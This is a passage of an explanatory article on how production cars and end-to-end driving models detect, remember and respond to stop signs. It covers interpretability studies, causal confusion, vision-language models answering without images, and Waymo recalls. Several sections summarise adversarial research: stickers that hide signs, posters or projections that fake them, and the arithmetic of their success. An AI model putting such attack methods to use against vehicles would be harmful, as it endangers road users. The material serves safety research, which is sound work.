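Three of the four cars remembered a sign in every run, even after 60 seconds, while the fourth, C1, never did. There is less evidence for stop signs alone, since only two of the cars recognised them and only one of those had a memory.

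In this design, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization, the system remembers a detected sign until the car has passed the sign's position, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically drops an object within 3 seconds of last detecting it. A map also can't be the explanation, because no map would include a sign that the researchers had just put on a rooftop.

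The cars in the test stood still while the sign was hidden, so the test doesn't show how accurately they would keep track of a sign's position during a long approach or around a bend. It also measured what the cars displayed, which may differ from how they would brake.

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped for a police officer directing traffic, lost sight of the officer behind crossing vehicles, then drove into the junction and collided with another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes federal recall filing 26E087000. Waymo completed a software update for the problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

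### Why memory makes a sign harder to hide and easier to fake

Suppose the approach to a junction contains m separate moments, each long enough for a car to detect a sign and store it. Someone puts a sticker on a real stop sign, and at each moment the sticker hides the sign from the detector with probability x. A single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign, so the sticker has to work at every moment. If the moments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

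chance of hiding the sign = xᵐ

Faking a sign takes only one success. If a poster makes the detector report a stop sign with probability x at each moment, it fails at that moment with probability 1 − x. It fails throughout the approach with probability (1 − x)ᵐ, and otherwise the car remembers a sign that isn't there:

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

| Success at each moment | Number of moments | Chance of hiding a sign | Chance of faking a sign |
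|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 10% | 10 | Almost 0% | 65% |

The same arithmetic applies to accidental mistakes. If a detector has a 50% chance of missing a sign behind leaves at each of ten independent moments during the approach, it has only about a 0.1% chance of missing it every time. But a detector with a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a stop sign at each moment has almost a 10% chance of storing a false one over the same ten moments. Without memory, the false report would disappear a moment later. Engineers who add memory therefore have reason to require stronger evidence before the car stores a sign.

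### Stickers on real cars

Wang and colleagues also tested whether stickers could hide signs from the four cars. They took three published designs, made two versions of each using different public detectors, and tried them on the five pairings of car and sign in the table. They tested each of the 30 combinations in three drives. The sticker worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors the stickers were not designed for.

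Memory explains only part of this result. Both successful stickers hid the stop sign from C2, which has a memory for stop signs. C1 has none, yet all six combinations failed against it. Something else must have protected C1, perhaps a detector that differed more from the public ones. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one potential major factor and leave a fuller explanation to future work.

The slow test speed may also have made the stickers look less effective than they would be in traffic. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away, which takes about 22 seconds. If a sticker had a 90% chance of working in each second, it would hide the sign for the whole approach only about 10% of the time. At 30 miles per hour, the same approach takes less than 4 seconds, and the sticker would hide the sign throughout at least 66% of the time.

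Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of memory at normal speeds by measuring attacks on public detectors and adapting the two formulas to the results. They divided the last 30 metres before the sign into six ranges, because a sticker may work well at one distance and badly at another. One design hid the sign in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%, but with memory, the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%, because the car would usually detect it at close range.

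For another design, Wang and colleagues compared a sticker that hides a sign with a poster that fakes one. In individual frames, hiding worked about three times as often as faking. With memory, faking worked more often, at an estimated 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. They calculated these estimates rather than measuring them on cars, and they did not try fake signs on the four production models.

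The estimates also depend on how quickly a car stores a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows exactly. The rooftop test showed only that 1 second is enough to store one. At 30 miles per hour, a car takes about two 1-second intervals, or about 45 intervals of 0.05 seconds, to cover the last 30 metres. Wang and colleagues averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds.

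A bigger problem for driving networks is the assumption that misses at different moments are independent. This may be roughly true for a detector that picks up a sign behind leaves only intermittently, but not for errors caused by the layout of the junction, which tend to last for the whole approach. In the extreme case where every moment has the same outcome, a 90% chance of missing the sign at one moment is still 90% over ten, so memory doesn't help.

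### Finding out why a car stopped

Just after the researchers hid the stop sign, C2 displayed a stop sign in front of an empty space. The car had seen the sign less than a minute before. A visitor who came up to the roof at that moment, unaware of this, might have concluded that the network had inferred the sign from the scene.

Videos of cars stopping at junctions without a visible sign can be misread in the same way. A car may stop when the current image shows no octagon for several reasons other than the network having learned what such junctions look like, and each explanation needs a different check.

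| Possible reason for the stop | How to rule it out |
|---|---|
| The map contains the junction or the sign | Build a temporary junction that no map includes |
| The car remembers a sign it saw earlier | Cover the sign before the car first comes within range |
| The cameras can still see part of the sign | Remove the sign completely |
| The car in front stopped | Repeat the approach on an empty road |
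| The car was slowing for a turn | Repeat it with a route that goes straight on |

If the car still stopped after all these checks, the most likely reason would be the image of the junction. But the car might still be following a rule such as Tesla's, which treats a stop line as sufficient reason to stop, so the researchers would have to remove the line too. They would also need to know how often the car stops at similar junctions where it has priority. If it stops at all of them, it is driving cautiously at junctions in general, and stopping at this one wouldn't show whether it had inferred a sign.

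A driver-assistance system like C2's at least displays which sign the car has stored. An end-to-end driving model may have no such display, and it can receive several of these inputs at once. AutoE2E, for example, could stop at an unsigned junction because of its map input, even if its camera images showed nothing useful.

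## What end-to-end driving models respond to

The driver-assistance software openpilot learned to stop at stop signs without anyone labelling a sign for it. Its developer, comma, introduced this behaviour in an early test feature called experimental mode. According to the release notes, *openpilot 0.9.0*, the car drives at the speed its model predicts a human would choose, so it slows for turns and stops at traffic lights and stop signs. The driver's cruise speed is only an upper limit. Comma warned users to expect frequent mistakes.

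The model learned by imitating human drivers recorded in comma's fleet. A recording of a stop shows the stop sign, the stop line, the crossing road and perhaps a braking car, but not which of them made the driver brake. The model can match the driver by using any of these cues that reliably predicts the stop. Some of openpilot's stops may not come from this learning, because a separate part of the software still maintains the distance to the vehicle in front.

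Comma trains the model in a simulator that redraws recorded scenes from new positions, using a rough estimate of depth, and a model can learn to exploit flaws in the redrawn images as a shortcut. To limit this, the company adds noise so that only about 700 bits of information per frame reach the driving outputs. An uncompressed colour picture of a sign 10 pixels wide and 10 high takes 2,400 bits, so the model has to discard nearly all of the image. But the presence of an octagon and the presence of a junction where people stop can each be encoded in a single bit, so the limit doesn't favour one over the other.

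### Causal confusion

A model that imitates drivers can also learn to respond to an effect of braking instead of its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other's have the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the network that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only when the network brakes, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian.

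This mistake is an example of causal confusion. It appears when the network drives, because the network's own actions then determine what it sees next. More recordings of the same kind don't reveal it.

A car's recent speed can have the same effect as the dashboard light. Suppose a driver brakes for four seconds at a stop sign and waits for another four, and the recording has four samples per second. A model that repeats the previous action is right in 31 of the 32 samples. It is wrong only in the first, when the driver starts to brake, but this means the model would never brake when driving by itself.

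De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving experiment in a realistic video game that fit this pattern. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove worse. The network without past positions covered almost twice the distance and averaged 3.4 collisions, compared with 6.5 for the other network, although the number of collisions varied widely.

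Unlike the dashboard light, a stop line stays on the road whoever is driving. Test drives in a city where every stop sign has a line would therefore expose a model that relies on the light, but not one that relies on the line.

De Haan and colleagues propose testing whether the light causes the braking by switching the light on or off and watching what the expert does. Researchers can test a trained model in a similar way by changing the image or the activity inside the network.

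### Splitting a network's activity into features

The activity inside a network is a long list of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features:

x ≈ Dz

Here x is the list of numbers from the driving model. D is a dictionary with one column of numbers for each feature, and z contains the strength of each feature. "Sparse" means that most of these strengths are zero.

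For example, suppose x has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features.

| Feature | Column in the dictionary |
|---|---|
| Stop sign | (1, 0) |
| Red light | (0, 1) |
| Car ahead | (0.6, 0.8) |

If x is (1.2, 1.6), the autoencoder can describe it as "car ahead" with a strength of 2, because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). It could also use "stop sign" with a strength of 1.2 and "red light" with a strength of 1.6. The first description is sparser, using one feature instead of two, so training favours it. That choice will usually be right if most scenes contain only a few of the things in the dictionary, but it would be wrong for a scene with a stop sign, a red light and no car.

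Training adjusts the dictionary so that Dz comes as close as possible to x, while only a fixed number of features can be active at once. Researchers usually name the features afterwards by looking at the scenes in which each one is strongest, so a feature they call "stop sign" might really respond to stop lines.

### Adding stop signs to a planner's images

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a simple planner they had built themselves. They analysed it with a sparse autoencoder and edited its camera images to add stop signs. The planner uses one front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route instruction (left, right or straight on). A pretrained vision transformer, which they left unchanged, represents the image as 1,024 patches.

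The planner combines these inputs in a list of 384 numbers called the query. The query starts with only the past motion and the route instruction, and four processing blocks then add information from the image. The planner uses the finished query to generate 50 possible paths for the next five seconds. It predicts how far each would be from the path a human took, and chooses the one with the lowest predicted error.

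The researchers trained the planner on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult situations, without labels for signs or lights. On validation scenes, its paths averaged 1.40 metres from the human driver's, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three other models. In a separate test based on human ratings, it had the highest overall score, but its 7.71 at intersections was lower than the 7.95 of one of the other models.

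They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the query after each block. Each autoencoder had 384 features, of which at most 24 could be active in a frame. In the last block, many features fell into four groups that tended to be active together: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The groups identified the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, but the planner receives that instruction as an input, which makes the result less impressive.

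To see how much the features depended on the image, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories, one stopped and one moving steadily. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction and the motion history. The planner therefore used the image, but these shares would change with different motion histories.

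A detector listed the objects in each of 1,000 scenes, a vision-language model proposed a change that suited the scene, and an image-editing model made the change. This produced 615 edited images.

| Edit | Number of images |
|---|---|
| Traffic light from green to red | 193 |
| Pedestrian added | 145 |
| Traffic light from red to green | 95 |
| Stop sign added | 46 |
| Stop sign removed | 25 |
| Stop sign moved | 3 |
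| Other changes to lights and pedestrians | 108 |

The planner received the original and edited images with the same motion history and route instruction, so any difference in its output came from the image. In one scene, changing a green light to red strongly changed a few features, and the planner switched from driving on to stopping completely. In another, adding a stop sign changed a different set of features and shortened the planned path. But elsewhere, adding a clearly visible sign barely shortened the path.

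The motion history may explain some weak responses, since it stays the same when a sign is added to a recording. The human driver had no sign to brake for, so this history usually suggests driving on. A planner that relies heavily on past motion would respond less to an added sign than to one it had been approaching for several seconds.

These edits also test sign cues more than context. Adding an octagon tests whether the planner responds to one in unchanged surroundings. Removing an octagon tests whether the surroundings alone are enough to make the planner stop, but Gagvani and colleagues left the 25 removals out of their main analysis. Removals have the opposite problem with motion history. If the driver was slowing for the sign, the motion history still includes that slowing, so the planner might keep braking even if it ignored both the sign and the junction.

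### Does the plan depend on the feature?

A feature can respond to a stop sign without affecting the planned path. Gagvani and colleagues therefore increased the strength of individual features and measured how much harder the planner braked. They compared the extra braking with how each feature had responded to three edits that should make a car stop: a red light, an added stop sign and an added pedestrian.

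The two results agreed only weakly. Strengthening a feature directly should increase braking if the edit strengthened that feature, and reduce braking if the edit weakened it. The directions matched in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit explained about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

Some features reliably controlled braking. Strengthening feature 137 increased braking by an average of 0.7 standard deviations, and braking increased in all 64 scenes where the feature was naturally most active. But this feature belongs to the group for fast straight driving, and its effect on braking doesn't show that it has anything to do with stop signs.

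A more direct test would add the sign while holding one feature at its original strength. If the sign normally shortens the path by 6 metres, but by only 1 metre when the feature can't change, most of the effect passes through that feature. If the path still shortens by 5 metres, the planner mainly uses other features, even if this one responds strongly to signs. Gagvani and colleagues measured how the sign affects the features and how the features affect braking, but they didn't run this combined test.

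The features also helped improve the planner. A small additional network, called an adapter, used them to predict the errors in the planner's scores for its 50 paths, then corrected the scores. This reduced the chosen path's average distance from the human's path by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. The chosen path's average rank, where 1 is the closest to the human's path, improved from 16.7 to 15.6.

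Most of that gain did not depend on the sparse autoencoder. An adapter that used the original query reduced the error by 2.74%, and one with a newly trained encoder of the same size reduced it by 2.86%. The sparse features added 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, less than a centimetre. They may make useful information slightly easier to extract, but the gain does not show whether the planner uses stop signs.

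All these tests were open-loop, meaning the planner's output never moved the car. A path that is slightly too long in one frame might be harmless if the planner corrects it in the next, or it might be the start of driving through the junction.

### When a car ahead affects the traffic-light score

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study two existing driving models, GTRS and iPad. GTRS is especially useful for studying context because it gives each possible path separate scores, including ones for collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights. The researchers placed the autoencoder just before the scoring stage to see which features affected each score.

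A feature's activation is its strength in a scene, and its attribution is its contribution to the score of a particular path. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active but lowered the score of the chosen path, which went straight on. A list of the most active features would wrongly suggest that the marking supported the decision.

One group of features responded to a vehicle ahead. Motzkus and Bernhard measured the influence of these features by replacing each one's strength with its average and recording how the scores changed. The features affected every score, including the one for obeying traffic lights. The researchers suggest that the model has learned a correlation, because a car close in front often means there is a junction or a traffic light.

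This result comes closest to showing that a driving model uses a braking car as a context cue for a stop sign. However, the researchers measured the influence in the ten scenes where each feature was strongest. Some of those scenes may have contained traffic lights, in which case the feature could be responding partly to the lights. Images with the same car ahead but different traffic lights would help to separate the effect of the car from that of the lights.

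More context can also prevent confusion between cars and traffic lights. In *Training traffic light behavior with end-to-end learning*, Wildi, Alahi and Visser (2023) worried that a network might mistake a car's rear light for a red traffic light. They added modules to a driving network in a simulator, one of which combined the features at each position with summaries of larger areas, up to the whole image. With the modules, the simulated car ran fewer red lights.

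Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features in GTRS that seemed to harm several scores. The model's overall driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The changed model drove more cautiously. Its score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, while its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. Its score for obeying traffic lights stayed at 0.999.

The improvement shows that these features affected driving, but not that they represented a mistaken idea about the road. Inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the original model's score from 0.524. With no features switched off, the score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across different sizes of the same type of autoencoder. Some of the gain may therefore come from disturbing the model in a way that happens to favour cautious paths. The study didn't test stop signs.

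Removing the rear camera's images from the input to iPad, an end-to-end driving model, changed none of the model's features, so those images had no effect on its plan.

### Removing people and vehicles

Researchers can also test a driving model without looking inside it, by removing something from the scene and comparing the planned paths. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, did this with pedestrians in six released models. Three were conventional planners and three combined vision and language. The researchers erased a pedestrian near the car's path and filled the gap with background. In a separate edit, they made the scene look like night but left the pedestrian visible. They then calculated two distances:

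F = average distance between the paths planned with and without the pedestrian

I = average distance between the paths planned in normal and night-style images

If a model uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting, removing the pedestrian should move its planned path much further than changing the lighting does. For all six models, removing the pedestrian moved the path only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far. Three of the models planned to drive 12% to 37% faster in the dark, where a driver might reasonably slow down.

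Even a large F doesn't mean the model avoids the pedestrian, because the path may move in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues found 787 cases across the six models in which the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian later walked. The pedestrian's presence moved the path by at least half a metre and increased the clearance by at least half a metre in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

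Some models rarely hit the pedestrian simply because they plan short paths. DiffusionDrive planned to travel only half as far as the human driver did, so its paths usually ended before they reached anyone. Similarly, in a stop-sign test, a model that plans short paths everywhere would appear to stop for signs, and only a comparison with the sign removed would show that the sign made no difference.

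These results probably exaggerate how badly the models would drive. Many of the recorded cars were standing still, so the researchers gave the models false speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second to create situations that required a response. The tests were open-loop, and one model had trained only in a simulator. A detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the edited images. But the night-style edit is a useful control that tests with stop signs should copy, because a response to an added sign means little if an irrelevant change moves the path as far.

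*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied SparseDrive, a planner that first detects road users and stores a set of features for each one. The researchers removed a road user inside the model, rather than from the image, by setting its features to zero. They then reran the planning stage and measured how much the planned path changed. They did this for 4,016 detected road users in 81 frames.

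To decide whether a road user should matter, they calculated a score from the geometry of the scene:

plausibility = detection confidence × the larger of path overlap and urgency × class weight

Path overlap measures whether the object is in the car's way, or soon will be. Urgency rises as a collision gets closer and is zero for an object that isn't on a collision course. The class weight is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

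On average, road users with high plausibility had 9.5 times as much influence on the path as those with low plausibility. However, the most influential implausible road user in each frame had an average influence of 0.048, about the same as the 0.046 of a typical plausible one. This comparison overstates the problem, because each frame contained about 50 road users, most of them implausible, and the largest of many small values will usually be well above their average.

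Guo and colleagues also built an artificial planner with known shortcuts, such as braking whenever there was a mailbox by the road. Their method found 89% of the objects that the planner wrongly relied on, and 95% of its flags were correct. In one scene, ignoring the flagged objects lengthened the planned path from 23.0 to 35.9 metres. This shows that the method can find the kind of shortcuts the researchers built in, but it doesn't show that real planners use them.

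The plausibility score would not work for stop signs. A sign beside the road is not in the car's path and will not collide with it, so its path overlap and urgency are both zero. A planner that correctly stopped for the sign would appear to rely on an irrelevant object, just like the planner that braked for mailboxes. Guo and colleagues applied the score only to road users, so this doesn't affect their results. A similar audit for signs would need traffic rules as well as geometry to decide which objects should matter.

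In an earlier study, *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020), Li, Chan and Chen removed objects from driving scenes to find out why a human driver had stopped. They trained a network to predict "Go" or "Stop" from about a second of video. When it predicted "Stop", they removed one vehicle or pedestrian at a time and ran the network again. They took the reason for the stop to be the object whose removal gave the highest confidence in "Go".

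| Reason for stopping or swerving | Accuracy of the method | Accuracy of a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 81.0% | 5.5% |
| Crossing vehicle | 43.0% | 15.1% |
| Parked vehicle | 39.8% | 6.4% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 27.0% | 7.1% |

The dataset also had categories for stopping at a sign and at a red light, but Li and colleagues left them out. They point out that removing the car in front doesn't mean the driver can go, because the light may be red. The same is true at a stop sign. If a driver has two reasons to stop, removing either one leaves the other, so a test that removes one object at a time can wrongly suggest that neither matters. The four versions of a junction described earlier, with and without the sign and the line, avoid this problem because one version has neither.

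Removing one object inside a network can also affect nearby objects. When several pedestrians were crossing together, removing any one of them made the network predict "Go", although the others were still in the road. The effect was weaker when the researchers painted the pedestrian out of the image instead. They suspect that the removal spread to nearby pedestrians through the network's receptive fields. A stop sign and its pole are even closer together, so removing one inside the network may also affect the other.

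Of these studies, only one edited stop signs.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Stop signs edited |
|---|---|---|
| Gagvani and colleagues | Lights, pedestrians and signs in the camera image | 46 added, 25 removed, 3 moved |
| Motzkus and Bernhard | Features inside the model | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Pedestrians and lighting in the camera image | None |
| Guo and colleagues | Detected road users inside the model | None |
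| Li and colleagues | Vehicles and pedestrians in the video | None |

The results for pedestrians may not carry over to signs. A pedestrian can appear almost anywhere, so the surroundings are a poor guide to whether one is present. Stop signs usually stand at junctions where drivers would slow down anyway, so a planner could ignore the signs and still match human drivers at most of them.

### Adding a stop-sign output to openpilot

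One possible solution is to give an end-to-end model extra outputs for the signs it detects. In *Real-Time End-to-End Stop Sign and Traffic Light Detection Development and Vehicle Testing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added two such outputs, or heads, to openpilot. One detects and classifies traffic lights, and the other detects stop signs and gives a confidence score. Both heads are small networks that use the features openpilot already computes for driving. They report high accuracy and stable behaviour on the road in a 2025 Nissan Leaf.

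A working stop-sign head shows that information about stop signs can be extracted from the shared features, but not that the driving output uses it. The driving output may give almost no weight to the features that the head learned to use for predicting stop signs. The rear camera in iPad is a more extreme case, since its input was available to the model but didn't affect the plan.

Wang and colleagues append the new outputs to the original ones so that openpilot's other driving tasks stay unaffected. The head's output therefore accompanies the planned path but doesn't control it. The display could correctly show a stop sign while the path continued through the junction, or the car could stop because of the line even though the head had missed the sign.

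The head itself could also use context, such as the stop line. Its confidence score would then partly measure how typical the junction is, even though it would appear to measure only how clearly the octagon is visible.

Erasing the sign from a video and recording both outputs would test these possibilities.

| After someone erases the sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The head stops reporting a sign, and the car no longer plans to stop | Both outputs depended on the sign |
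| The head stops reporting a sign, but the car still plans to stop | The driving output uses the junction, the line or the car's past motion |
| The head still reports a sign, but the car no longer plans to stop | The driving output depended on the sign, while the head uses the surroundings |
| The head still reports a sign, and the car still plans to stop | Both outputs use the surroundings, or traces of the sign remain |

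The head is still useful to engineers, who can search recordings for places where it detects a stop sign but the planned path doesn't include a stop. Some of those signs will apply to another road, but the remaining cases are worth checking for failures.

### Answers without images

Driving models that use language can describe their reasons, which seems a simpler way to find out what they respond to. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models' answers depend on the camera image. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 question-and-answer pairs about what other road users are doing, what they will do next and how the car should respond.

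Researchers tested 12 vision-language models under 17 conditions: one with clear images, 15 with image faults such as fog, darkness, motion blur or a failed camera, and one with no image. When given only the text of the question, the models often gave plausible answers that scored about as well as their answers with clear images.

Part of the reason is that driving is repetitive. In the dataset Xie and colleagues drew their questions from, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own future movement. A model that always gave this answer would appear to understand most scenes. Xie and colleagues balanced the answers in DriveBench to reduce this problem, but the wording of a question can still hint at its answer. For example, someone asked "Why should the car slow down at this intersection?" can guess that there is a stop sign without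 seeing the road.

In the odds calculation, a missing image has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a model can do no better than return the prior. Answering from the prior is reasonable if the output also makes clear that the image was missing. The tested models showed some ability to detect damaged images, but they mentioned the damage only when asked about it directly.

The scoring methods also made ungrounded answers hard to detect. Some compared the wording of an answer with a reference answer, and others asked a language model to grade it. A fluent explanation that mentions the usual hazards can score well on both, even if none of those hazards is in the scene. Xie and colleagues recommend grading with task-specific criteria and information about the scene.

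The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The text-only condition remains a useful check for any newer model. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a later benchmark, USB, that applies 20 kinds of disturbance to driving in unstructured environments and grades the decision and the reasoning separately. Separate grades would show whether a model gave the right explanation for a stop sign it did not detect, or stopped correctly but gave the wrong reason.

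## Stop signs in unexpected places and pictures of stop signs

Human drivers also expect stop signs at junctions and are more likely to miss one elsewhere. Experience strengthens this expectation, so it can make some signs harder to notice. Cars make mistakes that look similar, but a report of a car that braked for a picture of a stop sign or drove past a real one rarely shows which step in the driving system went wrong.

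### Where people look for stop signs

In *What controls attention in natural environments?*, Shinoda, Hayhoe and Shrivastava (2001) tested how well drivers detected stop signs in a virtual environment. The signs were visible only for limited periods, so a driver looking elsewhere could easily miss one. Detection depended heavily on the instructions given to the drivers and on the sign's immediate surroundings.

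*Eye guidance in natural vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) reports that the drivers who had to look for stop signs along an urban route made about 45% of their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, near intersections. They were also more likely to detect signs there than in the middle of a block. This difference in detection is better evidence than the 45% that the drivers had learned where signs usually stand. We can't tell from the 45% how strongly intersections attracted their gaze without knowing how much of the route was near one.

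Tatler and colleagues review evidence that conspicuousness explains little about where people look during a task, so even a red octagon may not attract a driver's attention everywhere. In one experiment, people walked through a virtual environment, avoiding some objects and bumping into others. A model based on visual contrast predicted that more than 70% of their fixations would land on the background, but only 15% did. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that drivers have to search for signs, and that they search more often where they have learned to expect them.

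People can revise such expectations quickly. In another experiment that Tatler and colleagues describe, some pedestrians repeatedly walked towards the participants as if to collide with them. Within a few encounters, the participants looked at those pedestrians sooner and for longer. A driving network's weights normally stay fixed while the car drives, so it can't adjust in this way.

Borowsky, Shinar and Parmet (2008), in *The relation between driving experience and recognition of road signs*, compared experienced and inexperienced drivers. They briefly showed both groups pictures of traffic scenes and tracked their eyes. Some pictures had a no-right-turn sign on the right, where drivers expect it, and others had it on the left. They did the same with a no-left-turn sign. Experienced drivers identified the signs better than inexperienced drivers when the signs were in the expected place,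 and worse when they were not.

The odds calculation predicts this pattern when the prior is strong and the view is poor, as it was here because the drivers saw each scene only briefly. The signs were turn restrictions, and the result may be weaker or stronger for stop signs, which have a unique shape.

In a report on the project, Borowsky and colleagues say that drivers identify a sign in two stages, first looking towards one side of the road and then working out what the sign there means. Experienced drivers tend to look to the right. Their paper *Sign location, sign recognition, and driver expectancies* attributes drivers' difficulty with misplaced signs to a well-learned routine for scanning the road.

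The comparison with cars is limited because a person who misses a sign on the left may never have looked at it, whereas a network that processes the whole camera frame receives the sign's pixels wherever they are. If the network misses the sign, it has failed to extract the octagon from those pixels or has given too much weight to the surroundings.

On ordinary roads, expectations help drivers far more than they harm them. According to *Self-explaining roads*, a review of research on vision and road design, experienced drivers learn which objects occur together and where to find them, which makes their search fast and efficient. Engineers can use this by building roads whose layout prompts drivers to behave correctly without much thought.

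Drivers can also miss the junction itself. *Reducing 'Failed to Detect' Crashes at Rural Crossroads* (Mackie Research, 2024), a New Zealand study, reports that nearly a third of crashes at rural crossroads appeared to happen because the driver who should have given way did not detect the crossroads. The surroundings at such places give too little warning, so the signs have to provide it. Adding common signs and markings greatly improved detection at most of the sites, but a white board behind the stop-ahead warning sign left some participants unsure what the sign was.

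### A sheriff on a billboard

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Science* in 2023 that a Tesla repeatedly braked for a billboard that showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign.

If the picture caused the braking, the car treated a pictured stop sign as a real one. The octagonal shape, red colour and lettering would have outweighed the surrounding cues that the sign was part of an advertisement. The repeated braking supports this explanation, since a random detector error would be unlikely to recur at the same billboard. This is still a single anecdote, and a better test would be to drive past again after the advertisement changed.

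This case qualifies the earlier conclusion that context matters most when the view is poor. In the invented example, a clear octagon had a likelihood ratio of 100,000 and raised the probability of a stop sign on an open highway to 99%. That ratio would be correct if 1 in 100,000 spots without a stop sign had a lifelike picture of one. A closer or sharper view of the octagon can't raise the probability above 99%, because a lifelike picture contains the same octagon.

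The surroundings can distinguish a real stop sign from a picture of one. Suppose a billboard's frame surrounds 99 in 100 pictures of stop signs, but only 1 in 10,000 real stop signs appear inside such a frame. Seeing the frame divides the odds that the sign is real by 9,900, so the probability falls from 99% to about 1%. Context matters here even though the view is perfect, because a picture of a stop sign produces the same pixels as a real one.

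A network may have little opportunity to learn to tell a picture of a stop sign from a real one, because such pictures are rare beside roads and ignoring the frame around them barely increases its training loss. Training may even reward the network for reporting a stop sign on a billboard, if the people who label the images draw a box around every red octagon, including printed ones.

Ignoring signs in unusual places would not solve the problem either, because drivers have to obey a road worker holding a stop sign, one of Karpathy's examples. The road worker looks much like the sheriff, since both scenes contain a person, a hand and an octagon away from any pole. More specific cues distinguish the picture, such as its frame, its flatness and a figure several times the size of a real person. Someone can also exploit the same weakness deliberately, for example by projecting a stop sign onto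 a surface.

### Signs that are larger than usual

A driver reported in 2022 that Teslas stopped too early at oversized stop signs. The driver suggested that the cars used a sign's apparent size to judge its distance, but this is only the driver's inference. The cars would have correctly recognised signs that applied to them and decided to stop, but stopped in the wrong place.

The geometry makes the idea plausible. For a simple camera,

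distance = real width × focal length ÷ width in the image

where the focal length and the width in the image are both in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide appears 15 pixels wide at 50 metres. A sign 1.2 metres wide also appears 15 pixels wide at 80 metres. A system that assumes every stop sign is 0.75 metres wide would therefore place the larger sign 30 metres too close.

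How early the car stops depends on whether it keeps updating its distance estimate. If it calculates the distance once, at 80 metres, and stores the sign's position, it could stop 30 metres early. If it recalculates continuously, the error shrinks as the car approaches, because the estimate is always five-eighths of the true distance. A car that aims to stop 5 metres before the sign would then stop 8 metres before it, which is 3 metres early.

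Other explanations also fit the report. Road authorities often use larger signs on wide or fast roads, where the stop line may be further from the sign or a car may brake earlier because it is travelling faster. Testing signs of two sizes in turn at the same junction would separate the effect of size from the effects of those differences. If size alone moved the stopping point, the network could use the surroundings to correct for it. For example, the place where the pole meets the road gives an estimate of distance that doesn't depend on the size of the octagon.

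### Stop arms on school buses

An American school bus has a folding stop sign, called a stop arm, on its left side. When the driver extends it and switches on flashing red lights, other drivers generally have to stop and wait. Since 2025, Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly driven past school buses with their stop arms out. The official documents describe more than one kind of failure. They do not support comparing the robotaxis with the people who missed stop signs in the middle of a block, even though a bus can also stop far from any junction.

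The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached the right side of the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its entire left side, passing near students getting off and then past the extended stop arm.

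Waymo said the car approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* This is plausible for the approach, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus. It is a weaker explanation for the end of the manoeuvre, when the car drove along the side with the stop arm.

Waymo described a different failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), when it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. Its cars had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then moved off too soon. The software includes a feature that keeps a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate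 that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

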